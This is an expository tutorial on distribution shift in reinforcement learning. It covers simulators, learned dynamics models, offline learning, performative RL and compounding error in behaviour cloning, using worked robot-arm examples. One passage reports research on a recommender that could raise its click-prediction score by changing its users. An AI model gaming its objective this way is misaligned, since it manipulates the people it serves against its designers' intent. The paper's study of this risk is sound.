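# Distribution Shift Built into Reinforcement Learning Problems: Simulators, Learned Dynamics Models and Human Video

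## How an agent's behaviour determines its data

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, the *agent*, acts in an *environment*, receives a score after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher scores over time. Engineers working on robots often cannot train the agent where it will eventually work, because trials there are slow, dangerous or expensive, so they train it somewhere else and then move it. The data it learned from therefore differ from the data it meets in use. This kind of difference is called *distribution shift*.

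An agent's actions largely determine what it observes next, so its data depend on its behaviour as well as on the world. Image classifiers also face distribution shift, but they usually have no influence on which image comes next.

### A robot arm and a block

Suppose a robot arm has to push a wooden block across a table onto a painted square, and it issues a motor command ten times a second. The *state* is everything about the arm and the table that affects what happens next, such as the joints' angles and speeds and the block's position and speed. The *observation* is what the agent receives, here a camera picture and some joint readings. A single picture does not show how fast the block is sliding, and the arm may hide the block. The *action* is the motor command. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action, since the same push does not always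 leave the block in the same place. The *reward* is the score, for example 1 when the block reaches the square and 0 on every other step. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions from what it observes.

Together these make up a *Markov decision process*. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) writes it as a list $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \gamma, d_0)$: the possible states, the possible actions, the dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the reward $R(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$, and a distribution $d_0$ over starting states. For the arm, $d_0$ describes where somebody puts the block before each attempt. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state and action, the history doesn't help predict the next state. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

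An agent with only a camera has a harder problem, because one image may not identify the state. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) add a set of observations and a rule $E(o \mid s)$ for how states produce them, and let the policy depend on the history of observations. Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a picture of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different action. A common and simple remedy is to give the policy the last few frames together, which for the arm would at least reveal the block's speed.

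The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ keeps the infinite sum finite and makes a reward worth more the sooner it arrives. With $\gamma = 0.99$, Murphy calculates, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. If $1-\gamma$ is read as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, the expected length is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. This is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of future steps that matter. For the arm, $\gamma = 0.95$ gives 20 steps, or two seconds. Later steps still count, since the first 20 carry about 64 per cent of the total weight and it takes about 60 to reach 95 per cent.

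### Which states the agent visits

Run the arm once and it produces a *trajectory* $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions. The probability of any particular trajectory is a product:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Every step contributes one factor from the policy and one from the dynamics. Alter either and the likely trajectories change.

It is often handier to ask how much time the agent spends in each state. The *visitation distribution* answers this. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it for a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mathcal{M}$. Write $\rho_t(s)$ for the probability that an agent which starts from $d_0$ and follows $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$. Then

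$$d^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}}(s) = (1-\gamma)\left[\rho_0(s) + \gamma\,\rho_1(s) + \gamma^2\rho_2(s) + \cdots\right], \qquad d^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}}(s,a) = d^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}}(s)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

In words: discount the probability for each step, and add up over all steps. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the shares sum to one. (Some authors, Levine and colleagues among them, also use a plain average over time steps.) Exchanging the order of the sums in the definition of return gives

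$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}}(s,a)\,R(s,a),$$

so for a given reward function the score depends on the policy only through the states and actions it visits.

A toy version of the block problem shows the distribution at work. Let there be two states: the block is in contact with the gripper, or it has slipped loose. On each step the arm pushes gently or pushes hard. A gentle push loses the block one time in ten, a hard push one time in two. Once the block is loose, the arm regains contact half the time whatever it does. Each attempt starts in contact, $\gamma$ is 0.95, and (for the toy only) every step in contact earns a reward of 1. Write $p$ for the chance of a slip and $x$ for the share of visits in which the block is loose. The block can be loose only because it slipped on the previous step, or because it was loose already and the arm failed to recover it.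 Hence

$$x = \gamma\left[p(1-x) + 0.5x\right], \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{\gamma p}{1 - 0.5\gamma + \gamma p}.$$

| Policy and table | Chance of a slip | Visits in contact | Visits with block loose | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle pushes, bare table | 0.1 | 84.7% | 15.3% | 16.9 |
| Hard pushes, bare table | 0.5 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 10.5 |
| Gentle pushes, waxed table | 0.5 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 10.5 |

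The world is the same in the first and second rows, with the same table, block and arm, but the loose block goes from appearing occasionally to making up nearly half of what the agent sees. If gentle pushes never slipped, the gentle policy's data would contain no loose blocks, and an agent that learned from it would have no evidence about how to get one back.

In the third row, somebody has waxed the table, so even gentle pushes slip half the time. The state frequencies are exactly the same as in the second row, so nobody could tell from them alone whether the policy or the table had changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the research literature in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They note that a policy can move into regions its dataset covers poorly while the dynamics stay the same, so a mismatch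 in visitation is not direct evidence that the environment has changed.

### Learning from one's own data and from other data

Many algorithms learn a second thing besides the policy. A *value function* is the return to expect from a given point onwards: $V^\pi(s)$ if the agent starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$, or $Q^\pi(s,a)$ if it first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. A *critic* is a learned estimate of a value function, usually a neural network, which trains alongside the policy and indicates which actions to favour. The estimate rests on a recursion:

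$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P,\; a' \sim \pi}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right].$$

The recorded data supply the reward and the next state $s'$, but the next action $a'$ comes from the policy under evaluation and may not appear in the data. A critic fitted to gentle pushes still returns a value for a hard push, but it does so by extrapolating.

Algorithms differ in whose actions they learn from. An *on-policy* method learns from data that the current policy has just collected, so it has to collect more after each update. An *off-policy* method can also use data from other policies, such as earlier versions of the same agent or a human operator, though it commonly keeps collecting fresh data too. An *offline* method learns only from a dataset recorded once, by what the literature calls a behaviour policy, and the agent acts in the environment only after training. Levine and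 colleagues give medicine as a case where offline learning may be the only acceptable option, since nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but hospitals already hold records of what doctors did.

To evaluate a new policy $\pi$ using data from a behaviour policy $\pi_D$, Jiang and Xie begin with importance sampling, which weights each recorded trajectory by its probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\pi_D$. Because both policies act in the same environment, the dynamics cancel, and the weight is the product of $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_D(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the steps. The method fails if the new policy takes an action that the old one never took. Even when the method is valid, the product can become very large. In their example, there is a single state with two actions, and the behaviour policy chooses between them with equal probability. Evaluating a policy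 that always takes the first action over 20 steps requires a recording in which the behaviour policy chose that action all 20 times. About one recording in a million meets this condition and has a weight of about a million, while the rest have zero weight.

This is absurd for such an easy problem, since a few trials of each action would give the answer. Methods that exploit the Markov property avoid the difficulty because they need examples only of the individual states and actions that the new policy will visit, not whole matching sequences. *Coverage* is the extent to which the training data include these states and actions. Such methods also have requirements for how well the learner can represent value functions, but their data requirements are far milder. The cancellation is unreliable when the data come from a different environment. The ratio then keeps a factor for the dynamics at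 every step, and these factors are usually unknown.

### What the supervised notion of shift leaves out

Supervised learning fits a function from inputs $X$ to labels $Y$, for instance from photographs to the names of animals. The standard theory assumes that training and test examples come independently from one distribution. Under that assumption, as Jiang and Xie recall, the error rate of a fixed classifier measured on $n$ test examples lies within $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of its true error rate with probability at least $1-\delta$. With ten thousand labelled photographs, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, however complicated the classifier. Distribution shift, in the ordinary sense, means that the training and deployment distributions differ, so $P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(X,Y)$. The difference may be in the inputs, the labels, or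 the relation between them.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects ten datasets with realistic distribution shifts. For example, a model learns to spot tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another, or learns to recognise wildlife in pictures from some automatic cameras and is tested on pictures from new ones. On each dataset, models trained with standard methods did substantially worse on the shifted test data than on data like the training set. Formally, each hospital or camera $d$ has its own fixed distribution $P_d$, and the training and test data are mixtures of these distributions in different proportions.

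Koh and colleagues restricted the benchmark to settings in which the data distribution does not depend on the model, which excludes recommendation systems, dialogue agents and fraud detection, among others. This restriction is sensible for a benchmark. If a wildlife classifier mistakes a deer for a goat, the same animals still walk past the camera the next day, so a fixed set of test photographs remains a fair test whatever the classifier predicts. A fixed set could not test the arm, because the policy's actions affect later images. If the policy misjudges where the block is, the arm pushes in the wrong place, the block moves somewhere else, and the next image is one that a better policy might never have produced.

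So the supervised definition is incomplete for an agent, because it compares two distributions that are given in advance, whereas the distribution an agent meets in use depends partly on what it has learned. In the offline case the mismatch is deliberate because, as Levine and colleagues observe, the point is to learn a policy that behaves differently from the dataset, and presumably better. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes distribution shift as a difference between the training data and the distribution of optimal policies, even though nobody may have run those policies yet.

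Wibowo and colleagues object to this loose usage. They would reserve the term for changes in the mechanism that generates the interaction, such as the dynamics or the sensors, and they do not count an ordinary policy update as such a change. On their usage, the arm that switches to hard pushes on the bare table has undergone no shift. Their distinction is useful for finding the cause of a failure. The broader sense of distribution shift covers any difference between the distribution of data a system learned from and the distribution it meets in use. It is more useful for predicting failures, because an arm that has never encountered a loose block is equally unprepared for one whether the hard push or the wax caused it.

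Three common ways of training an agent replace the *deployment process* (the policy, dynamics and sensors in force when the agent is used) with something easier to learn from. This substitute differs from the deployment process even if the world never changes. The first method uses a simulator, a program that computes how the arm and block would move. Jiang and Xie note that most empirical work in deep reinforcement learning runs in simulators, where an untrained agent's mistakes harm nobody. The second uses a fitted model. The engineer records what followed each action on the real arm, trains a network to predict it, and lets the agent plan or practise using its predictions. The third uses a recording of someone else, typically a video of a person pushing the block by hand, which shows no robot and includes no motor commands.

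## When a shift belongs to the problem formulation

Suppose an engineer trains a robot arm in a simulator whose table is slightly rougher than the real one. The decision to train in that simulator creates a distribution shift before the real arm has moved. This is *shift by formulation*, which is distribution shift that follows from the choice of training process and would exist even if the world stayed the same.

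Such a shift also differs from having too little data. An agent that has made only a hundred pushes on the real table has little basis for judging it, but more pushes on that table will help. Another million pushes in the simulator will only fit the policy more closely to the simulator's incorrect friction.

### The argument and its premises

The case for calling a shift part of the problem has five premises.

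1. The engineer wants a high return in the deployment process.
2. The engineer cannot get enough usable data from that process before the agent has to work in it.
3. The engineer therefore trains on data from another process.
4. This substitute differs from the deployment process in at least one component, such as the dynamics or the sensors.
5. Training fits the policy to the substitute.

If the difference affects situations that actually occur, the agent will learn from one distribution and encounter another, whether or not the world changes in the meantime. This argument shows only that a mismatch exists, not how much it reduces return, and sometimes the reduction is very small.

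Engineers often optimise something other than return in deployment, but the purpose behind their objective still determines which process counts as deployment. *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation* (2025), for instance, sets the goal of matching an expert's visitation distribution, using expert demonstrations from a simulator. This objective is a proxy, because the same problem statement includes transferring the policy to the real world, where both the dynamics and the reward may differ. If a researcher only wants a high score on a simulated benchmark, the simulator is the deployment process and there is no shift.

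The claim that data are scarce is easier to dispute. Levine and colleagues read the popularity of simulators in robotics as a sign that offline methods are deficient. They argue that hand-built simulators would be unnecessary in many cases if a policy could learn from existing records. On this view, engineers have the data but lack the methods. That may be right, but the records come from some earlier policy, so an engineer who abandons the simulator for the records has replaced one substitute with another. The argument also holds without the claim of scarcity, as long as the engineer does not train on deployment data, whatever the reason.

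Instead of training only in the simulator, an agent could start there and continue learning on the robot. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) finds that this switch can be abrupt. The policy picks actions that work well under the simulator's dynamics, but the real dynamics determine the results, and the critic may misjudge them even for familiar states and actions. This mismatch is present when learning on the robot begins, though further learning may eventually remove it.

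If a simulator is exact, the argument fails. Simulators for some games come close. For physical robots, *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt that the simulator is exact: a simulated agent often receives the complete state while a real one has only partial observations, and in most simulators commands take effect at once while real motors lag. The simulator may still be close enough that the mismatch does little harm, but the mismatch exists either way. For example, a policy that never lifts the block performs no worse if the simulator models falling blocks incorrectly.

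The most successful objection is to the last premise, because an engineer can use a simulator without fitting the final policy to it. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) trains a set of exploration policies in simulation, uses them to collect informative data on the real system, and then learns the task from those data. This can be efficient even where direct transfer fails. The exploration policies still encounter unfamiliar dynamics, but they can presumably tolerate more error because they only have to reach useful states. Whether using a simulator exposes the final policy to a shift therefore depends on what the engineer transfers from the simulator.

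### Where two processes can differ

"Differs in some component" needs a list of components. Wibowo and colleagues obtain one by writing out the probability of everything that happens in a single step, from the state $s$ through the observation $o$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$ to the reward $r$:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\;p(o \mid s)\;p(a \mid s,o)\;p(s' \mid s,a)\;p(r \mid s,a,s').$$

A separate mechanism, called a generating function, produces each factor. The first factor counts separately only at the start of an attempt, because the dynamics produce every later state.

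| Component | Factor | A difference for the robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Initial-state distribution | $p(s_0)$ | In training the block starts near the square; in the workshop people put it anywhere |
| Observation mechanism | $p(o \mid s)$ | The real camera points a few degrees lower than the simulated one |
| Policy implementation | $\pi_{\theta,\mathcal{I}}(a \mid s,o)$ | The arm's onboard computer rounds the network's numbers more coarsely |
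| Transition dynamics | $p(s' \mid s,a)$ | The same push sends the block further |
| Reward mechanism | $p(r \mid s,a,s')$ | The real sensor accepts a block that is only half on the square |

In the third row, $\theta$ is the parameters that learning adjusts, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the conditions under which the hardware executes them. Rounding changes $\mathcal{I}$, while an ordinary learning update changes only $\theta$.

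Each change is classified by where it enters the interaction. A differently coloured table belongs to the initial state if the colour is fixed before the attempt starts, whereas a lamp that moves during the attempt belongs to the dynamics. A moved camera belongs to the observation mechanism. Noise that corrupts the motor command after the policy has issued it changes the dynamics. Replacing the arm with another manufacturer's model changes both the dynamics and the initial state, because the same command now produces a different motion and the arm looks different from the start.

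Several changes can hide one another from the agent. In one of their examples, adapted here to the block, the block starts on the left 70 per cent of the time and the camera shows it on the correct side. Later, the block starts on the left only 30 per cent of the time, but the camera's picture is mirrored, so it still shows the block on the left 70 per cent of the time. The agent can't detect the change from the first images, only once the arm moves and its image goes the wrong way.

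The components matter because an agent may tolerate a change in one and fail under a change in another. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published scores for policies trained on simulated robot-hand tasks. The method PIE-G lost about 30 per cent of its success rate under severe colour changes and about 81 per cent under severe camera changes. SGQN lost about 64 per cent and 43 per cent, so which method lost less depended on the type of change. These percentages are approximate because the training scores come from published curves. Wibowo and colleagues also classified eleven studies by the component each one varied, and none varied the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. The selection was illustrative, so this is weak evidence about the field as a whole, but both components can easily change when a policy moves from a simulator to hardware.

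### Which mismatches count

The components allow a strict definition of the narrow usage that Wibowo and colleagues prefer. A shift means that, for given policy parameters, at least one generating function differs between the two situations. If obstacles move one cell per step by a fixed rule, the agent's observations keep changing but no shift has occurred. A shift occurs if random moves replace that rule. A learned model's errors do not automatically count as a shift, since the environment's dynamics may be unchanged.

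Other authors define shift in terms of the data. In *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022), Tasche describes dataset shift as a difference between the joint distributions of features and labels in training and testing. He adds that its causes vary so much that a catch-all treatment is difficult if not impossible. Researchers in supervised learning have usually kept the broad term and divided it into types. Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) has separate sections on covariate shift, prior probability shift, sample selection bias and domain shift, among others. In reinforcement learning, Luo, Li and colleagues compare the probabilities of whole trajectories in *SAMBO-RL* (2024) and count both a wrong model and a changed policy as sources of shift.

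Under the strict definition, a claim of robustness has a definite scope. The definition also avoids the odd result that every learning agent undergoes a distribution shift at every update. But it leaves out the coverage gap in offline learning, where the agent may still fail badly even though the environment is unchanged. Wibowo and colleagues acknowledge this and list the gap as future work.

Learned dynamics models are harder to classify. The mismatch between a simulated pendulum and a real one is classified as a dynamics shift, even though nothing in the world changed, because the agent trained under one set of dynamics and worked under another. A policy that trains inside a learned model is in the same position, because the model generates its training transitions. It is hard to see why a program fitted to data should be treated differently from one written by hand. The word "automatically"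 perhaps allows the learned model to count in the same role as the simulator, and the definition seems to require it.

The broad definition covers all of this, since it requires only that the two distributions differ. However, it doesn't identify the cause of the difference, as the waxed table showed. Shift by formulation needs the broad definition because one of its main instances is a policy that departs from its recorded data in an unchanged world. The five components are still the best way to state where a particular mismatch comes from.

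### The trajectory ratio

The comparison that Luo and colleagues make takes only a line of algebra. Let a policy $\pi_D$ generate the training data under dynamics $\hat P$, and let the agent use policy $\pi$ under the real dynamics $P$. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ in either process is the starting probability times one policy factor and one dynamics factor per step. Divide the training probability by the deployment probability. If attempts start in the same way in both processes, the starting probabilities cancel. Write $g_t$ for the step's dynamics ratio, $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)$ divided by $P(s' \mid s,a)$, and $h_t$ for its policy ratio, $\pi_D(a \mid s)$ divided by $\pi(a \mid s)$, where $s$, $a$ and $s'$ are the state, action and next state at step $t$. Then

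$$\frac{\hat p_{\pi_D}(\tau)}{p_{\pi}(\tau)} \;=\; \left(\prod_t g_t\right) \times \left(\prod_t h_t\right).$$

The first product is the dynamics factor and the second is the policy factor. A ratio above one means that the trajectory is more common in training than in deployment. The formula applies only to trajectories that the deployment process can produce, because the denominator is zero for all others. The ratio is the inverse of the importance weight, except that the dynamics factor no longer cancels.

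Because the ratio is a product, small differences multiply. Take the gentle-push policy from the toy problem, which keeps the block in contact with probability 0.9 per step on the real table. Let the simulated table be a little rougher, so that the probability there is 0.945. Each step of unbroken contact contributes a factor of 1.05. Over 50 steps, or five seconds of pushing, this gives

$$1.05^{50} \approx 11.5.$$

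An unbroken five-second push happens about once in 17 attempts in the simulator and once in 194 on the real table, so an engineer who watched only the simulator would think it was fairly common.

Despite the elevenfold trajectory ratio, the policy's return is only about 7 per cent lower on the real table than in the simulator. With the simulator's slip rate of 0.055, the earlier formula for the toy problem gives a return of 18.2, against 16.9 on the real table. The difference in return is much smaller than the trajectory ratio suggests because the arm can recover a loose block, so one slip ruins an unbroken push without ruining the return. The two measures would be closer in a task where a single slip ended the attempt. The trajectory ratio is therefore useful for finding where a mismatch enters, but it is a poor measure of how much the mismatch affects the return.

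Luo and colleagues also consider each factor alone. If only the dynamics differ, training gives too much weight to trajectories that the model makes too likely and too little to the rest. If only the policies differ, the training objective weights each reward by how often the old policy visited that state and action relative to the new one. Good actions that the old policy rarely took then count for too little, which pulls the new policy back towards the old. They illustrate both effects in a one-dimensional grid world, where an agent moves left or right. Slight model errors distorted the value estimates enough to lead the learned policies away from the best one, and the difference between policies slowed learning.

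The grid world is tiny, and the second effect can be interpreted differently. Many offline methods deliberately keep the new policy close to the old one because the critic can only extrapolate beyond the recorded data. Luo and colleagues treat this pull toward the old policy as an obstacle, and add a bonus for departing from it and a penalty for transitions that the model makes too likely. Whether the pull hurts or protects depends on how good the estimates are beyond the data, and the ratio contains no information about that.

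### The ratio in the three settings

For a policy trained in a simulator and then frozen, the policy factor is one at every step because the policy is the same in both places, so only the dynamics factor is left. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* considers only this case, in which the environments differ only in their dynamics, and leaves the question of visual differences open. The simplification depends on the sensors and the onboard computer behaving as they did in training. If the real camera blurs the block, the policy receives a different picture in the same state and may choose a different action. Including the observations in the trajectory accounts for this difference by adding a third product, of $\hat p(o_t \mid s_t)/p(o_t \mid s_t)$.

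With a learned dynamics model, both the policy factor and the dynamics factor shift. The model is fitted to transitions that an old policy $\pi_D$ produced on the real arm, and a planner then uses it to predict the results of a new policy $\pi$'s actions. The policy factor differs between the recordings and the new policy's behaviour on the real arm, and the dynamics factor differs between the trajectories the planner computes and the ones the arm will produce. These shifts are connected because the model is likely to be least accurate for actions that the old policy seldom took, and a planner that searches for high predicted returns may favour those actions.

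Nobody can write down the ratio for a video of a person pushing the block. The policy factor needs the probability that the person took action $a_t$, and the video records no actions. Guessing them would not be enough, because the formula requires the same $a_t$ in the numerator and the denominator, and the person's actions are muscle contractions while the robot's are motor commands. The dynamics factor cannot be computed for the same reason. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that classical imitation learning theory assumes the learner and the expert share the same dynamics, which a hand and a gripper do not.

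In principle, we can still compare the person and the robot by ignoring their bodies and taking the ratio of the probabilities that each moves the block along a given path. A large ratio of the person's probability to the robot's would mean that the person often moves the block in a way the robot seldom does. But this ratio no longer splits into a dynamics part and a policy part, so we cannot tell from it whether the robot is choosing badly or is physically unable to follow the path.

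### Hard cases

A Go program practises on an exact copy of the rules and can play as many games as its computers allow, so the problem formulation builds in no shift in the rules. It does build in a shift in opponents if the program trains against copies of itself and then plays people. This is a change in dynamics if the opponent's replies are treated as part of the program's environment, and a change in one player's policy if the description includes both players. Wibowo and colleagues observe that the classification of such changes depends on the description adopted. Under either description, the mismatch comes from the choice of training partner and exists before the program's first game against a person.

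In **offline learning**, the environment is the real one and only the policy factor differs from 1. Under the strict definition, this is a coverage gap rather than a shift. It is still a clear case of shift by formulation, because the engineer has replaced the new policy's data with the old policy's, and the mismatch appears even if nothing in the world changes. More recordings may help, but only if the old policy sometimes takes the actions that the new policy would take.

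In on-policy learning on the robot itself, each update changes what the arm does and therefore the data it collects, but the engineer substitutes nothing for the real table, and the next batch comes from the updated policy. The data lag the policy by one update, which is a distribution shift in the broad sense but usually a mild one. According to *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, shifts in fully online learning are often gradual even with a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, because the current policy keeps adding new data to it. A simulator-trained critic starts without any data from the robot. If it overestimates the value of an action there, the next update favours that action, and the arm may move further into states that the critic's training data barely covers.

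Suppose a robot trains on its own hardware and works well for a year, until its bearings wear and its joints loosen. Wibowo and colleagues call this change in dynamics during use non-stationarity, as opposed to a difference between training and deployment. It is not shift by formulation, because it would not have occurred if the world had stayed the same. The same looseness would have counted as shift by formulation if the engineer had trained the robot in a simulator with new bearings when the real ones were already worn.

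One could also include the amount of wear in the state. Wear then increases by a fixed law, like the obstacles that move by a fixed rule, and no generating function changes. The year-old robot has only reached a state that its training data never included. Both descriptions are legitimate, so whether the world stayed the same depends on what the state includes. Most engineers would leave bearing wear out, because the robot does not measure it.

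A video recommender learns from what people click, and its suggestions affect what they will want to click later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a shift that an algorithm causes through its own predictions or behaviour. The paper's concern is that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks could improve its score by changing its users, which its designers never intended.

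*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) expresses this in terms of decision processes whose dynamics and reward depend on the deployed policy. Deploying $\pi$ produces an environment $M(\pi)$ with dynamics $P_\pi$ and reward $r_\pi$. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the dynamics and reward stay fixed whatever the policy. The dependence on the policy creates two distinct goals. If $V_{\pi'}^{\pi}$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in the environment that has adapted to $\pi'$, a *performatively optimal* policy has the highest $V_{\pi}^{\pi}$, its return after the environment has adapted to it. A *performatively stable* policy is the best available in the environment it has produced, so retraining there gives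 no reason to change it.

Mandal and colleagues separate the two with a single state and two actions, which can stand for recommending a documentary or a comedy. If the system recommends documentaries with probability $\theta$, a documentary earns $\tfrac12 - \epsilon\theta$ and a comedy earns $\tfrac12 + \epsilon\theta$, for a small positive $\epsilon$. The more documentaries people see, the less each one earns. The average reward per step is

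$$\theta\left(\tfrac12 - \epsilon\theta\right) + (1-\theta)\left(\tfrac12 + \epsilon\theta\right) = \tfrac12 + \epsilon\theta(1-2\theta),$$

which is highest at $\theta = \tfrac14$. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.95$. The best policy recommends documentaries a quarter of the time and has a return of 10.5. An engineer who examines its data will see that comedies earn 0.55 and documentaries 0.45, and will retrain the system to recommend only comedies, expecting a return of 11. The users respond, comedies drop to 0.5, and the return is 10. Now both actions earn the same and further retraining finds nothing to improve. The engineer has reached a stable policy that is worse than the one it replaced.

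The mistake was to use an environment that had adapted to the old policy in place of one that would adapt to the new policy. This mismatch comes from the choice of training process, so it is shift by formulation, provided "the world stayed the same" means that people still respond to recommendations by the same rule. Users who change with age or fashion, regardless of what the system recommends, are more like the bearings example.

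Most work on this problem studies repeated retraining and the conditions under which it converges. Mandal and colleagues prove that it does if the environment responds smoothly and weakly enough compared with a penalty term in the training objective. The resulting policy is stable for the penalised objective but not guaranteed to be the best one. Chen and Huang give an algorithm that finds the optimal policy in polynomial time, under a similar condition on the strength of the penalty. The environment may also respond slowly, because people take time to adjust to a changed platform. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the environment depend on its own previous dynamics as well as on the current policy. In such a setting, a trial in the first week after launch would measure users who are still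 largely adapted to the old system.

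## How small errors carry an agent into unfamiliar states

*Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning of a policy from a demonstrator's observations and actions. An engineer steers the robot arm by remote control through a few hundred pushes, records each camera picture with its motor command, and fits a network that predicts the command from the picture. The arm, table and camera are the same in training and in use, so the dynamics factor of the trajectory ratio is one at every step. The policies differ only because the network copies the engineer imperfectly. This makes behaviour cloning the simplest case for studying how a small mismatch grows.

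Suppose the network pushes slightly too far to the left, and the block turns a little. The engineer never let the block turn, so no training picture shows it at that angle. The network must extrapolate, so its next command will probably be worse, and the block turns further. This is *compounding error*, which grows because each mistake changes the input to the next decision. No fixed test set, including demonstrations held back from training, will reveal the problem.

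### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Let an attempt last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and write $C(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. The learner $\hat\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$ then satisfy

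$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result.

The proof is short if the expert is deterministic. If the learner and the expert start in the same state and face the same random outcomes, their runs are identical until the learner's first wrong action, so until then the learner visits only states that the expert visits. The error probabilities at the $T$ steps of the expert's path average $\epsilon$, so they add up to $T\epsilon$, and the chance that the learner ever leaves the path is at most this sum. Once it has left, it can lose at most 1 per step, or $T$ in total. The expected loss is therefore at most $T^2\epsilon$, where one factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the learner can err and the other from the number of steps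 an error can affect.

Take an attempt of 100 steps and a learner that errs 1 per cent of the time on the expert's states, independently at each step. If it never recovers from an error, the chance that it has left the path by step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$, and the expected number of bad steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 37.$$

If it corrects every error immediately, the expected number is 1. The table also includes a learner that has a 50% chance of recovering on each step, like the arm with the loose block.

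| Error rate on the expert's states | Steps | Bad steps, no recovery | Bad steps, recovery half the time | Bad steps, immediate correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37.2 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 1% | 200 | 114.3 | 3.9 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Without recovery, doubling the length of the attempt roughly triples the number of bad steps at the higher error rate and nearly quadruples it at the lower one. The growth is closest to quadratic when errors are rare, because frequent errors soon spoil most of the attempt and leave few good steps to spoil. For the same reason, the bound of 100 bad steps in the first row is loose.

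An agent that can recover from small errors, even unreliably, avoids most of the damage they cause. However, good demonstrations may show little about how to recover, as with the data from gentle pushes, which never lose the block.

The bound cannot be improved in general. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and receives its own last output as input. After an error, the program stays wrong until a second error happens to cancel the first. With 100 steps and a 1 per cent error rate, the example's formula gives about 29 mistakes.

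### Asking the expert about the learner's states

One remedy for the lack of data on the states the learner reaches is to let it reach them and then ask the expert what to do there. Ross and colleagues introduced this idea as DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

1. The expert performs the task, and the engineer records the states and actions.
2. The engineer trains a policy to match the expert's actions on these data.
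3. The policy controls the arm, and its errors lead it into new states.
4. The expert labels each of these states with the action they would have taken in it.
5. The engineer adds the labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
6. The engineer repeats steps 3 to 5 and finally keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert may also control the agent for a random share of the steps. Otherwise the first policies, which make many mistakes, would fill the dataset with states that later policies never visit.

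Step 4 needs an expert who can say what to do in the states the learner reaches. Old demonstrations cannot replace the expert, because they cover only the states the expert visited. In *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis*, Koprulu, Li and colleagues (2024) warn that querying an expert this way may be too arduous, or impossible, in many practical cases. A person who steers a robot arm well by reacting to its motion may be much less reliable at choosing the right motor command from a recorded image.

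The guarantee for DAgger uses a different error rate. Let $\epsilon'$ be the probability of a wrong action on the states that the *learner* visits. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon'.$$

This follows from comparing a series of runs. The learner controls every step of the first run. In each later run the expert takes over one step earlier, starting with the last step, until after $T$ changes the expert controls the whole run. Each change alters the expected cost by at most $u$ times the probability that the learner and expert disagree at that step.

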